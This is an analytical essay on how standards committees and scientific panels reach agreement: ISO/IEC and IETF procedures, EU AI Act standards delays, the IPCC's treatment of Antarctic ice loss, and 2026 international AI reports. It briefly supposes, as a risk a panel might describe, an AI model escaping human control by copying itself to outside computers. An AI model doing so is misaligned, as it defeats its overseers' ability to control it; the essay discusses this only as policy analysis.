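Committees that write technical standards rarely let one member block a text by objecting to it, as Russia or the United States could at the weapons talks. But a member can often delay a standard by asking for another draft or another meeting. When the technology changes every few months, a standard that arrives three years late may be little better than none.

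### From proposal to published standard

Countries take part in ISO and IEC through their national standards bodies. Those that commit to working on a committee are its participating members. Under the 2026 ISO/IEC rules, a new standard normally goes through five stages before publication.

| Stage | What happens | What it takes to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating members vote, usually for 12 weeks | Two-thirds of those voting in favor, and at least four or five members supplying experts |
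| Preparation | The experts write a working draft | Consensus among the experts |
| Committee | Members comment on the draft for 8 to 16 weeks | The chair judges that members have reached consensus |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote for 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favor, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | All national bodies vote on the final text for six weeks | Same as for enquiry |

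Consensus is required only in the middle of this process, and even there a chair who is unsure whether there is consensus can accept a two-thirds vote. At the later ballots, a minority can stop the standard only if it is large enough. If 30 participating members vote and nobody else does, eight votes against are enough. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments don't count. A country therefore can't formally reject a standard just because it would be expensive for local companies, though it can probably find a technical objection if it wants one.

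The voting and comment periods add up to 38 weeks at their usual lengths, and disagreement adds more. The committee must respond to every comment. If two participating members oppose the secretariat's plan for moving a draft forward, members have to discuss the draft at a meeting. If they can't agree there, the committee has up to 12 weeks to circulate a new draft, and members then have at least eight more weeks to comment. A few extra rounds can easily add a year.

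A participating member can also appeal a decision that it believes broke the rules or harms trade, safety, health or the environment. Appeals against drafts must raise a question of principle or a threat to the organisations' reputation. Work continues during an appeal, up to and including the final vote, so an appeal is a fairly weak way to delay a standard.

The time limit may help a project's opponents more than its supporters. ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 months. Opponents who would lose a vote could therefore still stop the project by prolonging the discussion. The committee can instead publish unresolved work as a *technical specification*, which has a lower status than a full standard. A contested safety requirement might survive in that form, but fewer companies may feel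 obliged to follow it.

Outsiders will rarely know who caused a delay. Participants are not allowed to comment publicly on what others said in meetings, and the secretariat must destroy any recordings once members approve the minutes.

### Judging an objection by its reasons

Under the IETF's rough consensus, a few people with an unanswered objection can hold up a proposal that a hundred people support. Resnick also gives the reverse case, in which five supporters prevail over a hundred opponents.

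In this example, six experts are designing a protocol. Five want to keep a well-tested algorithm, and the sixth wants to replace it with a more elegant one that runs especially well on the sixth expert's hardware. The five reply that the existing algorithm works well enough and that a new one would be risky. The sixth then recruits a hundred people, mostly colleagues, to post messages of support. The chair asks each of them for new information and gets no reply. The chair may declare rough consensus for the five, because they have answered the only argument against them.

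This rule would be a useful protection for a committee on frontier AI, where a large developer could send far more people than a university or a charity. It also discourages chairs from relying on quick polls. Participants at IETF meetings sometimes hum for or against an option, which helps the chair decide where to start the discussion. Resnick warns that even a hum can silence someone with an essential concern if the room sounds overwhelmingly in favor, and that the order of the questions can change the result.

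One person can hold up a decision by repeatedly raising the same point. In a 2004 internal review, the IETF admitted that it had no effective way to deal with someone who was holding up progress without also shutting out people with a genuine reason to reopen a decision. Resnick suggests that the chair state the objection, summarise the answers and ask whether anyone has a different one. The chair needs good technical judgement, and members must be able to appeal the chair's decision. This approach works best for questions that have technical answers. Engineers can show that a test misses a certain kind of cyberattack, but engineering alone can't settle how much risk the public should accept.

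### Waiting for the other side to give up

Some disputes continue even after everyone understands the arguments, because each side hopes the other will tire first. Farrell and Simcoe (2009), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, model this as a *war of attrition*. (The *RAND Journal of Economics* published the article in 2012.)

In the model, two companies each propose a standard, and each knows only the quality of its own proposal. They can't compromise or pay each other, so the dispute ends when one concedes. If the winning proposal has quality *q*, its sponsor receives *Wq* and the other company receives *Lq*. Both prefer either standard to none, but *W* is larger than *L*, perhaps because the winner has already built its products around its proposal. Farrell and Simcoe measure this *vested interest* as *v* = (*W* − *L*)/*L*. If the winner gets twice as much as the loser,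 *v* is 1.

At every moment, each company decides whether to hold out a little longer. Waiting delays the benefits of having any standard, which lose value at a rate *r* per year. But the rival might concede in the meantime, and that is worth more to a company with a good proposal. The company with the better proposal therefore holds out longer and wins. In equilibrium, a company with a proposal of quality *q* concedes at time

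*t*(*q*) = (*v*/*r*) × ln[*μ*/*K*(*q*)]

if its rival has not already done so. Here *μ* is the average quality of all possible proposals, and *K*(*q*) is the part of that average that comes from proposals better than *q*. If every quality between 0 and 1 is equally likely, this simplifies to *t*(*q*) = −(*v*/*r*) × ln(1 − *q*²).

Suppose two AI developers propose different tests for whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. The proposals have qualities of 0.5 and 0.9, the benefits lose value at 10% a year, and the winner gets one and a half times as much as the loser, so *v* is 0.5. The developer with the weaker test concedes after 1.4 years. If the winner got twice as much as the loser, it would concede after 2.9 years. Delay also grows when both proposals are good. If the qualities were 0.8 and 0.9 and the winner again got one and a half times as much, the dispute would last 5.1 years,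 even though choosing the wrong test would matter very little.

In the model, companies in a fast-moving field settle sooner, but they don't waste less. If the benefits lost value at 50% a year, the first dispute would last about three and a half months instead of 1.4 years. But each month of delay would lose more of the value, so the total loss would be the same 13% of the standard's value. Reducing vested interest would lower that loss, for example by limiting what a winner can charge others for using its patents.

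Choosing at random can be better than waiting. The standard would be worth 0.67 on average if the committee could identify the better proposal immediately, and 0.50 if it tossed a coin. A war of attrition gives 0.59 when *v* is 0.5 and 0.46 when *v* is 2, after subtracting the loss from delay. Tossing a coin is better than a war of attrition once the winner gets more than about 2.4 times as much as the loser.

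Farrell and Simcoe also consider a neutral member who lets the companies argue for a while and then picks a winner at random. The best time to step in is after 1.4 years when *v* is 0.5 and after 1.2 years when *v* is 1. The neutral member doesn't need to know which proposal is better, because most sponsors of weak proposals will already have conceded. A government can play a similar role by promising to accept whatever a committee agrees on by a certain date, and to decide for itself if there is no agreement by then.

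The result that the better proposal wins depends on assumptions that may not hold. Farrell and Simcoe point out that companies may be patient for reasons other than having the better proposal, and that large firms often need a standard less urgently than small ones do. The assumption that both sides prefer any standard to none is a bigger problem for AI safety. A developer facing expensive tests may prefer to have no standard at all. It then loses nothing by waiting and can hold out forever with a poor argument. The model also includes only the companies' gains and losses, so harm to the public during the delay gives neither side a reason to concede.

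### When business joined the internet's standards body

The IETF is an unusually good test of whether higher stakes slow a committee down. It started in 1986 with mostly academic and government researchers. As the internet became a business, the share of participants from private companies grew from about half in 1993 to over 80% in 2001. In *Standard Setting Committees* (2010, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012), Simcoe used the IETF's public archives to measure how the time it took to reach agreement changed.

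Simcoe collected 3,521 drafts that IETF working groups received between 1993 and 2003 and analysed the 2,601 that their authors revised at least once. To estimate how commercial each group was, Simcoe measured the share of email addresses on its mailing list that belonged to ".com" or ".net" organisations and called this share the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

A simple comparison would have been misleading, because commercial groups may also work on harder technical problems. But IETF groups also publish informational and experimental documents, which go through the same process without becoming official standards. Companies have little reason to fight over these. Simcoe therefore estimated an equation of the form

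*T* = *αS* + *βD* + *τ*(*D* × *S*) + other factors

where *T* is the number of days to agreement, *D* is the business share, and *S* is 1 for a standard and 0 for any other document. The number of interest is *τ*, the extra delay that a higher business share brings to standards but not to the other documents.

Each additional percentage point of business participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took. The 30-point rise during the 1990s added about eight months, compared with an average of 774 days per standard. The estimate fell to 5.4 days when Simcoe compared documents from the same working group, and rose to 12.3 days when he corrected for the possibility that groups had turned contested standards into informational documents. The effect was strongest for software applications and data transport, where companies were developing new products, and weaker for the older protocols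 underneath.

Proposals with authors from universities or non-profit organisations took three to six months longer than others. Simcoe suggests that these authors had less to offer companies in return for support. Safety researchers who propose an AI standard could have the same problem.

The study makes a good case that commercial conflict causes delay, though companies weren't randomly assigned to working groups. It doesn't show that the delay was always wasteful. In Simcoe's model, members can make concessions and the technology improves while they bargain, so some delay leads to a better standard. Companies that intend to build a product may also find real faults that academics would miss.

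Groups could also use the IETF's informational and experimental documents to publish ideas that were too controversial to become standards. One such document proposed changes to how computers respond to network congestion. The IETF published it without endorsing it, engineers experimented with the idea, and its supporters later resubmitted it as a standard. A committee on AI could publish a disputed safety test in the same way, so developers could try it before members agreed to require it.

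### Europe's late AI standards

The EU's AI Act sets general duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that employers use to screen job applicants. Technical standards are supposed to supply the details. A company doesn't have to follow the standards, but if it does, the law presumes that it has met the corresponding duties. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards, and they gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21.

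CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* reports that more than 300 experts from 24 countries took part in a meeting in Norway in May 2025, alongside more than 1,000 specialists in national committees. The standards were due that August, but Euronews (2025) had already reported in April that the work would run into 2026. In slides for the Council of the EU, the standards bodies later projected that the first standards would arrive in the second half of 2026, around or after the August date when the high-risk rules were due to take effect.

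CEN and CENELEC then changed their procedures. In September 2025 they stopped registering new AI projects that were not part of the Commission's request, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, a confederation of European trade unions that takes part in the committee. In October they adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an "exceptional package of measures". They assigned the delayed drafts to small groups of selected experts and let a standard that passed its public enquiry skip the separate final vote.

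MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) reports that several key people involved in the work opposed this departure from the usual consensus process. Their concern is understandable. A small group can finish sooner partly because fewer people can object, and a concern held by only a few national experts is then more likely to depend on the public enquiry to be heard. But keeping every expert involved in every draft would probably have delayed the standards further. At the committee's meeting in Copenhagen that November, the Commission was still pressing for the "long-overdue" standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

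In 2026 a new EU regulation delayed the AI Act's main high-risk rules by 16 months, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). The duties stayed the same, and separate rules requiring companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI still took effect in August 2026. High-risk AI inside products such as machinery has until August 2028 to comply. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) also gives 2028 as the year the whole Act will apply.

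### Disagreement or too much work?

JTC 21's schedule was unrealistic from the start, so stalling by interested members does not by itself explain the delay. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that European standards take six years on average. JTC 21 had a little over two. The Commission also requested the standards before legislators had agreed on the Act's final text, which was not published until July 2024, so for the first year the experts were writing detailed rules for a law that could still change.

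In their slides for the Council, CEN and CENELEC listed technical complexity, the time needed to include different views, and the large number of experts who had never drafted a standard as reasons for the delay. Only the second involves disagreement, and some of that time may have gone to reading and answering comments from hundreds of people. The pause on new projects also suggests that experts' time was scarce. Still, the organisations had an obvious reason to attribute the delay to difficult work rather than to disputes among their members.

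Simcoe's method could help separate these causes. If JTC 21's standards took much longer than its technical reports on similar subjects, and the gap was largest where companies had most at stake, conflict would be the likelier explanation. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, and public information about the committee's discussions is limited. A watchdog group complained to the European Ombudsman after asking the Commission about the committee's transparency rules and the range of its experts. The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). For now, the late start and the workload are enough to explain why the committee missed August 2025, though disagreement may also have prolonged the delay.

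The postponement may affect how future committees behave. Under the original law, the high-risk duties would have applied in August 2026 with or without standards. Without standards, companies would have had to work out for themselves how to comply, so they had a good reason to want the standards finished. Once legislators respond to late standards by postponing the duties, companies that dislike the duties benefit when standards are late. There is no public evidence that anyone slowed JTC 21's work for this purpose, but members of the next committee will know that doing so could work.

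In October 2026 the Commission proposed to cut the average time for European standards from six years to four. The Brussels Times reports that the proposal would set clearer deadlines and clarify when the Commission can use "common specifications", rules it adopts itself if full standards are not ready. With this power, the Commission resembles the neutral member in Farrell and Simcoe's model. The power could work well if companies expect the Commission to keep to the deadline and can't hope for a milder text from it than from the committee.

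### A code written by appointed chairs

The EU used a different process for general-purpose models, which include frontier AI. The AI Act called for a *code of practice* to show developers how to meet their duties until standards exist. The Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, including Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the working group on technical ways to reduce risk. They wrote the text after consulting nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, governments and civil society. They had to consider the comments but did not need anyone's agreement.

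Work on the code began on 30 September 2024. The chairs published drafts in November, December and March, and the final code on 10 July 2025. They missed the legal deadline of 2 May by about ten weeks but finished before the duties took effect on 2 August. They were much faster than JTC 21, but they had to write only one voluntary document for a small number of developers, while JTC 21 had to write a set of standards for many industries.

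The chairs' list of *systemic risks*, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models, changed between drafts:

| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | On the main list | Developers must always assess it |
| Cyberattacks | On the main list | Developers must always assess it |
| Loss of control | On the main list | Developers must always assess it |
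| Manipulation | On the main list | Developers must always assess it |
| AI that automates AI research | On the main list | One of the abilities to consider when looking for risks |
| Large-scale discrimination | On the main list | Not on the list of four, but developers must consider risks to fundamental rights |

Loss of control, probably the most contested of these risks, stayed in every draft. Discrimination is much better documented, but by the third draft it had become optional for developers to consider. Civil society groups objected that the AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights. A reasonable reply is that the definition also requires a link to the special abilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler systems can discriminate too. The final text partly met the objection by requiring developers to look for other systemic risks, including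 risks to fundamental rights.

The drafting kept loss of control and dropped discrimination, so drafting does not always remove severe and disputed risks. One likely reason is that the rule let no company veto the item on loss of control. Another is the choice of chairs. Different chairs with the same powers could have kept discrimination and dropped loss of control, and participants who disagreed could only have complained.

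Companies could still refuse to sign the code. By August 2025 about two dozen had signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Refusing gave a company less power than a veto would have, because the Act's duties apply to developers whether or not they sign. Meta still had to show that it complied with the Act, and it couldn't weaken the code for everyone else.

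### Which frontier risks the standards cover

The code is much more specific about frontier risks than the main consensus standards. In 2023, ISO and IEC published guidance on managing AI risks (ISO/IEC 23894) and a standard for how organisations manage AI (ISO/IEC 42001). A developer can use both to assign responsibility, assess risks and check whether its safeguards work. But neither sets out how to test whether a model could help build a biological weapon or evade human control, or what result should stop its release. A company could follow the management standard carefully and still set its own risk limits too high.

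JTC 21's standards cover subjects such as risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Some of this would also be useful for frontier models. Better security, for example, reduces several risks at once, because an attacker who steals a model can remove its safeguards. But the Commission asked for standards on high-risk systems, which the Act defines mainly by how people use them, and not for tests of dangerous abilities in general-purpose models. The lack of such tests therefore reflects the request more than any objection within the committee.

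Standards for frontier models would be harder to write in any case, because researchers are still developing many of the tests for dangerous abilities. A committee can standardise a test once laboratories agree on how to run it and get similar results. If a committee started today and took the three years that ISO and IEC normally allow, it would be choosing tests for models that do not exist yet. It could partly avoid this by standardising how developers report their tests and who checks them, and leaving the tests themselves in a document that experts can update more often.

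## How evidence rules cut off worst cases: sea level in climate assessments

Unlike a standards committee, which can wait until laboratories agree on a test, a scientific panel has a publication date and may have to write about a danger that its usual methods can't measure. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has had this problem for decades with the West Antarctic ice sheet. Most of the ice sheet rests on ground below sea level, and its movements are hard to model. If it disintegrated, the sea would rise by 3 to 6 metres over a few centuries to a few millennia. Scientists disagree about how much of that rise could happen by 2100.

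### How the IPCC reaches agreement

Teams of scientists write the chapters of each IPCC report by assessing published research. Each report has a short summary for policymakers, which government representatives and scientists must agree on line by line. Hulme treats the two processes as different kinds of consensus, and notes that even participants disagree about what the result represents. Some think an IPCC statement contains only what nearly all the experts can accept, while others think it captures the full range of their opinions. The rules for summaries allow minority reports, but hardly anyone uses this option.

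Authors grade many findings on two separate scales. *Likelihood* is a probability, and "likely" means at least 66%. *Confidence* describes the quality of the evidence and how much experts agree about it. Authors can therefore report a possibility with low confidence without estimating its probability.

Persistence also affects what goes into a chapter. For *Inside the IPCC*, O'Reilly, Vardy and colleagues attended twelve authors' meetings and conducted more than 200 interviews. They observed that the views of established white men from Europe and America were often over-represented in the final text. Authors with less standing were more likely to stop pushing for their views, often because they had other responsibilities.

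### The ice that the 2007 report left out

The IPCC's first three reports, published between 1990 and 2001, left rapid ice loss out of their sea-level tables because they judged it improbable in the next hundred years. New observations then showed parts of West Antarctica changing much faster than the models had simulated. Some experts thought this was a temporary fluctuation, but many others reconsidered their views. For its 2007 report, the IPCC no longer had a model it could rely on, and its experts didn't agree on a replacement.

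*Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) describes four options for the scientists writing the assessment. They could use the old models and explain their faults, publish a variety of simpler estimates, present their figure as a probable lower bound, or include only what they could calculate reasonably well. They chose the last and projected a rise of 18 to 59 cm by the end of the century. The projection included the expansion of warming seawater and the melting of glaciers and ice-sheet surfaces. For the flow of ice into the sea, they assumed that the recent rate would continue. Leaving out the disputed changes in that rate therefore had the same effect on the total as predicting that the rate would not change.

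The assessment disclosed the omission. Its sea-level chapter estimated that faster ice flow could add up to 17 cm under the highest emissions, which would have raised the top of the range to about 76 cm, but the totals left it out. A column heading in the summary stated that the range excluded rapid changes in ice flow, and the text noted that "larger values cannot be excluded".

O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, used interviews and IPCC documents to find out how this happened. They concluded that the new data were the main cause, but that new writing teams and a new chapter structure made the uncertainty harder to handle. None of the people they interviewed about the case mentioned pressure to reach consensus. Several authors said the decision was the best judgement possible with the information they had.

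Other IPCC teams working on the same report handled disagreement differently. The team assessing climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if carbon dioxide doubles, showed the full spread of plausible values. The working group on climate impacts gave a range for the long-term loss of ice and stated its confidence in it. The need for consensus alone therefore can't explain the omission. The sea-level team sought a single estimate it could agree on and left the item out when it found none. It could have settled for a meta-consensus that several estimates were credible and published them all.

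The climate scientist Judith Curry, a frequent critic of the IPCC, came to a similar view in *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (2012). She found no "shenanigans" by the scientists but would have included the full range of plausible scenarios.

*The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) argued that governments now needed this range more than agreement. Consensus had helped establish that climate science was credible, but it also drew attention to expected outcomes, and the published numbers then became fixed in policymakers' minds. Suppose a city is choosing the height of a flood barrier that will last a century. If a sea-level rise of 50 cm is most likely but 150 cm has a one-in-twenty chance, the second figure could easily matter more to the design.

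The 59 cm figure was low for other reasons besides ice flow. In 2010, the IPCC author Stefan Rahmstorf pointed out on the climate science blog RealClimate that the calculation stopped at 2095 and assumed 5.2°C of warming, although the report's own temperature range went up to 6.4°C. Correcting both would add about 20 cm. The models had also underestimated past sea-level rise, and allowing for that would bring the total to 119 cm. Rahmstorf doubted that the IPCC would ever have published a figure that was too high by the same amount.

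### Erring on the side of least drama

Brysse and colleagues think the 2007 decision reflects a wider tendency, which they call "erring on the side of least drama". In their account, scientists value restraint and objectivity, so they demand stronger evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. They also fear raising a false alarm more than underestimating a danger.

Much of the evidence comes from comparing projections with later measurements. The IPCC's 2001 report projected that sea level would rise less than 2 mm a year, but it rose 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic summer sea ice shrank faster than any model in the 2007 report had simulated. None of the IPCC's projections at that time included the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release.

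Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested to the researchers that scientists' best guesses about future climate were often more pessimistic than the ones they published. In 1992, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The winter was warmer than expected, and no hole formed. Newspapers accused the scientists of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said the agency would wait for a complete story before issuing another such press release. Geologists also resisted the idea that a meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs, although no industry or government had a stake in the answer. This suggests that political pressure is not the only cause of scientists' caution.

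But some of the IPCC's projections were accurate, and others were too high. Its 1990 report projected more warming and faster sea level rise than followed. The temperature projections in its next three reports, taken together, were about right. The IPCC also made somewhat stronger claims about hurricanes than a separate group of ten experts did. Its 2007 report greatly exaggerated how soon the Himalayan glaciers could disappear, though Rahmstorf attributes this to one author's use of an unreliable source. In a review for the fact-checking site Science Feedback, Alexis Berg of Harvard rejected the claim that scientists had completely underestimated climate change, and said their projections had been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s.

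The comparisons are also few, and some cover only about 15 years. Two of the most important use much of the same data. Brysse and colleagues describe them as the work of different groups, but Rahmstorf contributed to both. The evidence is fairly good for sea level and Arctic ice, but too limited to show that climate scientists in general underestimate danger.

It is weaker still as evidence about consensus, because a scientist writing alone could be just as afraid of a false alarm. Brysse and colleagues suspect that the tendency is stronger in groups, and point out that individual scientists published estimates of up to two metres soon after the 2007 report. But those scientists had newer research to draw on, and people with striking results may be keener to publish. A proper test would compare the IPCC authors' private estimates with the figure they agreed on.

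### Why a caveat was not enough

*Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023) traces how the IPCC's treatment of rapid ice loss changed over three decades.

| Report | Assessment of rapid Antarctic ice loss this century | How the report presented it |
|---|---|---|
| 1990, 1995 and 2001 | Improbable | Left out of the projection tables |
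| 2007 | Authors could not assess its likelihood | Separate estimate in the chapter, warning in the summary |
| 2013 | Could add several tenths of a metre | Warning in the text and tables |
| 2019 | Could push the rise above the likely range (low confidence) | Extra bars beside a chapter graph |
| 2021 | Could help to add more than a metre under high emissions | Separate column in the main table, dashed curve in the summary |

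The 2013 report shows how easily users can overlook a warning. Kopp and colleagues examined five regional assessments that used its numbers but had no IPCC author among their own writers. The 2013 chapter gave the sea about a two-in-three chance of staying within the projected range, but four of the five assessments took this chance to be 90%. Four also considered extra ice loss from Antarctica, but only one gave the IPCC's warning as the reason. Five cases are few, but they suggest that keeping a risk in the text does little good if readers mainly reuse the numbers.

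### The dashed curve of 2021

The 2021 report replaced the single estimate with what statisticians call a *probability box*, which combines a separate probability distribution for each method. The published range runs from the lowest 17th percentile that any method gives to the highest 83rd percentile, so it widens as the methods disagree more. Suppose one method gives a range of 60 to 90 cm and another gives 70 to 160 cm. Averaging them would give 65 to 125 cm, but the box runs from 60 to 160 cm.

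The authors made two of these boxes for very high emissions. The first used two projects that each combined many ice-sheet models, and gave a likely rise of 63 to 101 cm by 2100, with medium confidence. The second added two disputed sources and reached about 160 cm at the top, with low confidence. One source was a single Antarctic model in which tall ice cliffs collapse and expose more cliffs behind them. Bassis notes that nobody has observed this process in nature. The other source was a structured expert judgement study, which collected specialists' probability estimates under fixed rules. A dashed curve in the summary for policymakers follows the top of the second box.

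The disagreement was too large for a single range to be very useful. For 2300, again with very high emissions, the model with collapsing cliffs gave a rise of 9.5 to 16.2 metres, while the other methods gave 1.7 to 6.3 metres. The two ranges don't overlap, so a figure halfway between them would have matched neither view.

The IPCC labeled the curve a "low-likelihood, high-impact" storyline, meaning a description of how a particular outcome could come about. But its definition of low likelihood includes outcomes whose probability is "not well known", so readers may think the IPCC judged this outcome improbable when it could not judge how likely it was. The curve is also not a true worst case, because the method that sets its height leaves a 17% chance of an even greater rise if emissions are that high.

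Clase's *New Study Unveils the Human and Scientific Dimensions* describes how O'Reilly and Oppenheimer studied the making of this curve. They interviewed all 18 lead authors of the sea-level chapter, in a total of 71 interviews, and observed all four of the IPCC's lead author meetings. O'Reilly found that the lead authors had "strong, diverging views". In ordinary science they would have waited for the dispute to settle, but the IPCC's deadlines forced them to proceed without a resolution. The storyline let them show a possible outcome with severe effects without presenting it as likely.

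The evidence had also improved since 2007, when estimates of rapid ice loss were only beginning to appear and peer reviewers had not yet checked them. The 2021 report could draw on published studies. It could also copy formats that American states and cities had tried. California and New York City had shown an extreme scenario beside their ordinary projections, and New Jersey had used probability boxes. The new format was therefore probably only part of the reason the worst case was included. But the 2013 report already had a rough figure for the extra ice loss, and few planners seem to have acted on its warning, so the format probably mattered more for keeping the risk visible once it was in the report.

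Oppenheimer co-wrote the 2007 critique, the study of the omission, the paper on least drama, the review by Kopp and colleagues and the study of the curve. Some of his co-authors also worked on several of these or on the IPCC reports. These researchers had unusually good access, but a study by outsiders would be a useful check.

### The cost of showing a worst case

Some scientists worry that planners will act on extreme projections too soon. Lipscomb (2025) warns that a new result can lead planners to build the wrong defences, and then confuse them when later research contradicts it. Lipscomb's example is an influential study that projected rapid sea-level rise from Antarctica. Lipscomb proposes that planners act on a claim only after a diverse group of experts has judged the evidence strong enough. The US government's highest scenario for 2100 fell from 2.5 metres in 2017 to 2.0 metres in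 2022, after the IPCC's new assessment, so a city that had built for the higher figure might have wasted money.

A panel can publish a scenario without advising everyone to prepare for it. In 2019 the IPCC noted that planners who can easily adapt a project later often use the likely range, while those responsible for critical infrastructure also consider higher figures. Maryland's experts still kept their less certain projections out of the main table because they feared readers would miss the difference in confidence.

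Nobody has yet shown that the 2021 format leads to better planning, and Kopp and colleagues call this an open research question. The campaign group ICCI reports in *Without Emissions Cuts, A Real Risk of Extreme Sea-level Rise by 2100* (2026) on an April 2026 study which argues that the IPCC's next assessment should continue to show extreme risks.

### What an AI panel could copy

A panel on frontier AI could also present a risk without endorsing it as likely. If members disagreed about whether a model could escape human control by copying itself to outside computers, they could describe the steps this would require, mark the scenario low confidence and put it in the same table as their agreed findings.

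The numbers would be much harder to copy. Sea-level researchers had satellite measurements, records of ancient warm periods and many models based on the same physics, so they could agree on a likely range and draw the disputed curve beside it. AI researchers have no comparable models of how a system might cause a catastrophe, no past catastrophes to test them against and no common unit like centimetres of sea level. If an AI panel drew a similar graph, both curves might rest mostly on expert judgement, and the solid one could look far more reliable than it was.

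The IPCC's reliance on published research would also exclude more evidence in AI than it does in climate science. Developers hold many of the relevant test results and may not publish them, and new models can appear before reviewers have checked studies of the old ones. An AI panel would probably have to accept some unpublished evidence, which would make it harder to keep out badly supported claims. It could still require every worst case to include a specific mechanism and at least one experiment showing that part of it can happen.

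## Who decides when experts disagree: scientific reports on AI

A panel can print a disputed worst case beside its agreed findings only if somebody has the authority to include it. Three international documents on AI from 2026 handle this differently. For the International AI Safety Report, a chair decides. The UN's scientific panel speaks as a group. The Singapore Consensus collects points on which a large conference broadly agrees.

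| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel | Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts | More than 30 writers under a chair | 40 members, with three staff to help edit and draft | Three lead writers and four other coordinators |
| Who comments | Outside specialists, advisers from 29 countries and three international bodies, companies, civil society | The members themselves | A steering committee of 14 and more than 100 participants |
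| Who has the last word | The chair | The panel, with no stated voting rule | Not stated |
| What happens to a remaining objection | Footnote or appendix under the 2024 rules; not stated for 2026 | A general disclaimer covers it | Not stated |

All three groups wrote about loss of control over AI systems, a contested and high-stakes risk, so readers can compare how each handled the same dispute.

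### A chair with the last word

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) contains the rules for the first Safety Report. The chair, Bengio, appointed the writers and had the final say on scope and wording. Each country that had attended the Bletchley summit could nominate an adviser, as could the UN. The chair and the secretariat had to seek consensus among these advisers, and the chair decided if they didn't find it. The advisers then saw a near-final version, and any who still disagreed could have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. The Irish adviser's complaint about the tone of the interim edition was one such dissent.

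These rules avoid the problem in Underdal's law, because the least enthusiastic adviser can't limit what the text says. But they also make the text depend heavily on one person, the chair. If the chair misjudges which risks matter, the advisers can do little more than add footnotes. The same document offers some protection through its principle that the writers should acknowledge where and why experts in the wider field disagree.

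The UK government wrote these procedures only for the first report, whose two versions appeared in May 2024 and January 2025. It asked for a review before any later report. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a similar process for the 2026 edition. Outside specialists read early drafts, and the advisers, senior scientists, companies and civil society groups then comment on a combined draft. The writers use comments "where appropriate", and the chair keeps "ultimate responsibility". The description doesn't mention footnotes for dissenting advisers, so if readers find no dissent in the 2026 edition, they can't tell whether every adviser was content or whether advisers no longer had the option of a dissenting footnote.

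### Without the United States

The United States backed the 2025 edition but not the 2026 one, as Bengio confirmed when it came out in February. It is not on the list of countries that nominated advisers. The US government does not appear to have given a public reason. The report makes no policy recommendations that it could have objected to. It may have been pulling back from international work on AI in general, as it had refused to sign the Paris statement a year earlier. But a few weeks after the report came out, it supported the New Delhi declaration, which never mentions safety or risk. That makes it somewhat more likely that the US objected to the report's subject or tone, though this is guesswork.

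If the report had needed unanimous approval, the United States could have held out for changes, as it did in the talks on autonomous weapons. Because the chair had the final say, it could only decline to endorse the report. Researchers at Stanford, Harvard and MIT still helped write it, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed it. But the report lost the support of the government probably best placed to act on it. According to the UN panel, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers.

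### Forty members and one text

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gave the UN panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. The resolution specifies how many co-chairs the members elect, where they present their report and what conflicts of interest they must disclose, but not how they should settle a disagreement. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), from Oxford, had proposed that a separate advisory council aim for consensus on the final report and, if that failed, approve it by a two-thirds majority. It also mentioned notes of dissenting opinions.

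The members first met on 3 March 2026 and published their report on 1 July, after meeting once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, their findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", unlike the IPCC's summaries, which governments must approve.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes the contents of its report in a disclaimer as "a broad consensus among its members" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. The members say they are in "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" (presumably meaning "unanimous"). They don't say how many members had to agree with a statement for it to be included, so a sentence in the report might have had the support of all 40 members or of 25.

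### Accepting a statement without believing it

John Beatty and Alfred Moore argue in *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010) that a group of scientists can reasonably adopt a position that some members still think is wrong, if the members agree after a proper discussion to let it stand as the group's. They call this *deliberative acceptance*, building on the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's work on how groups hold views. They think a scientific group's authority comes from the quality of its discussion, which is better when it includes a minority that the others can't dismiss. Demanding unanimity does harm, in their view, because it discourages scientists from being open about their disagreements.

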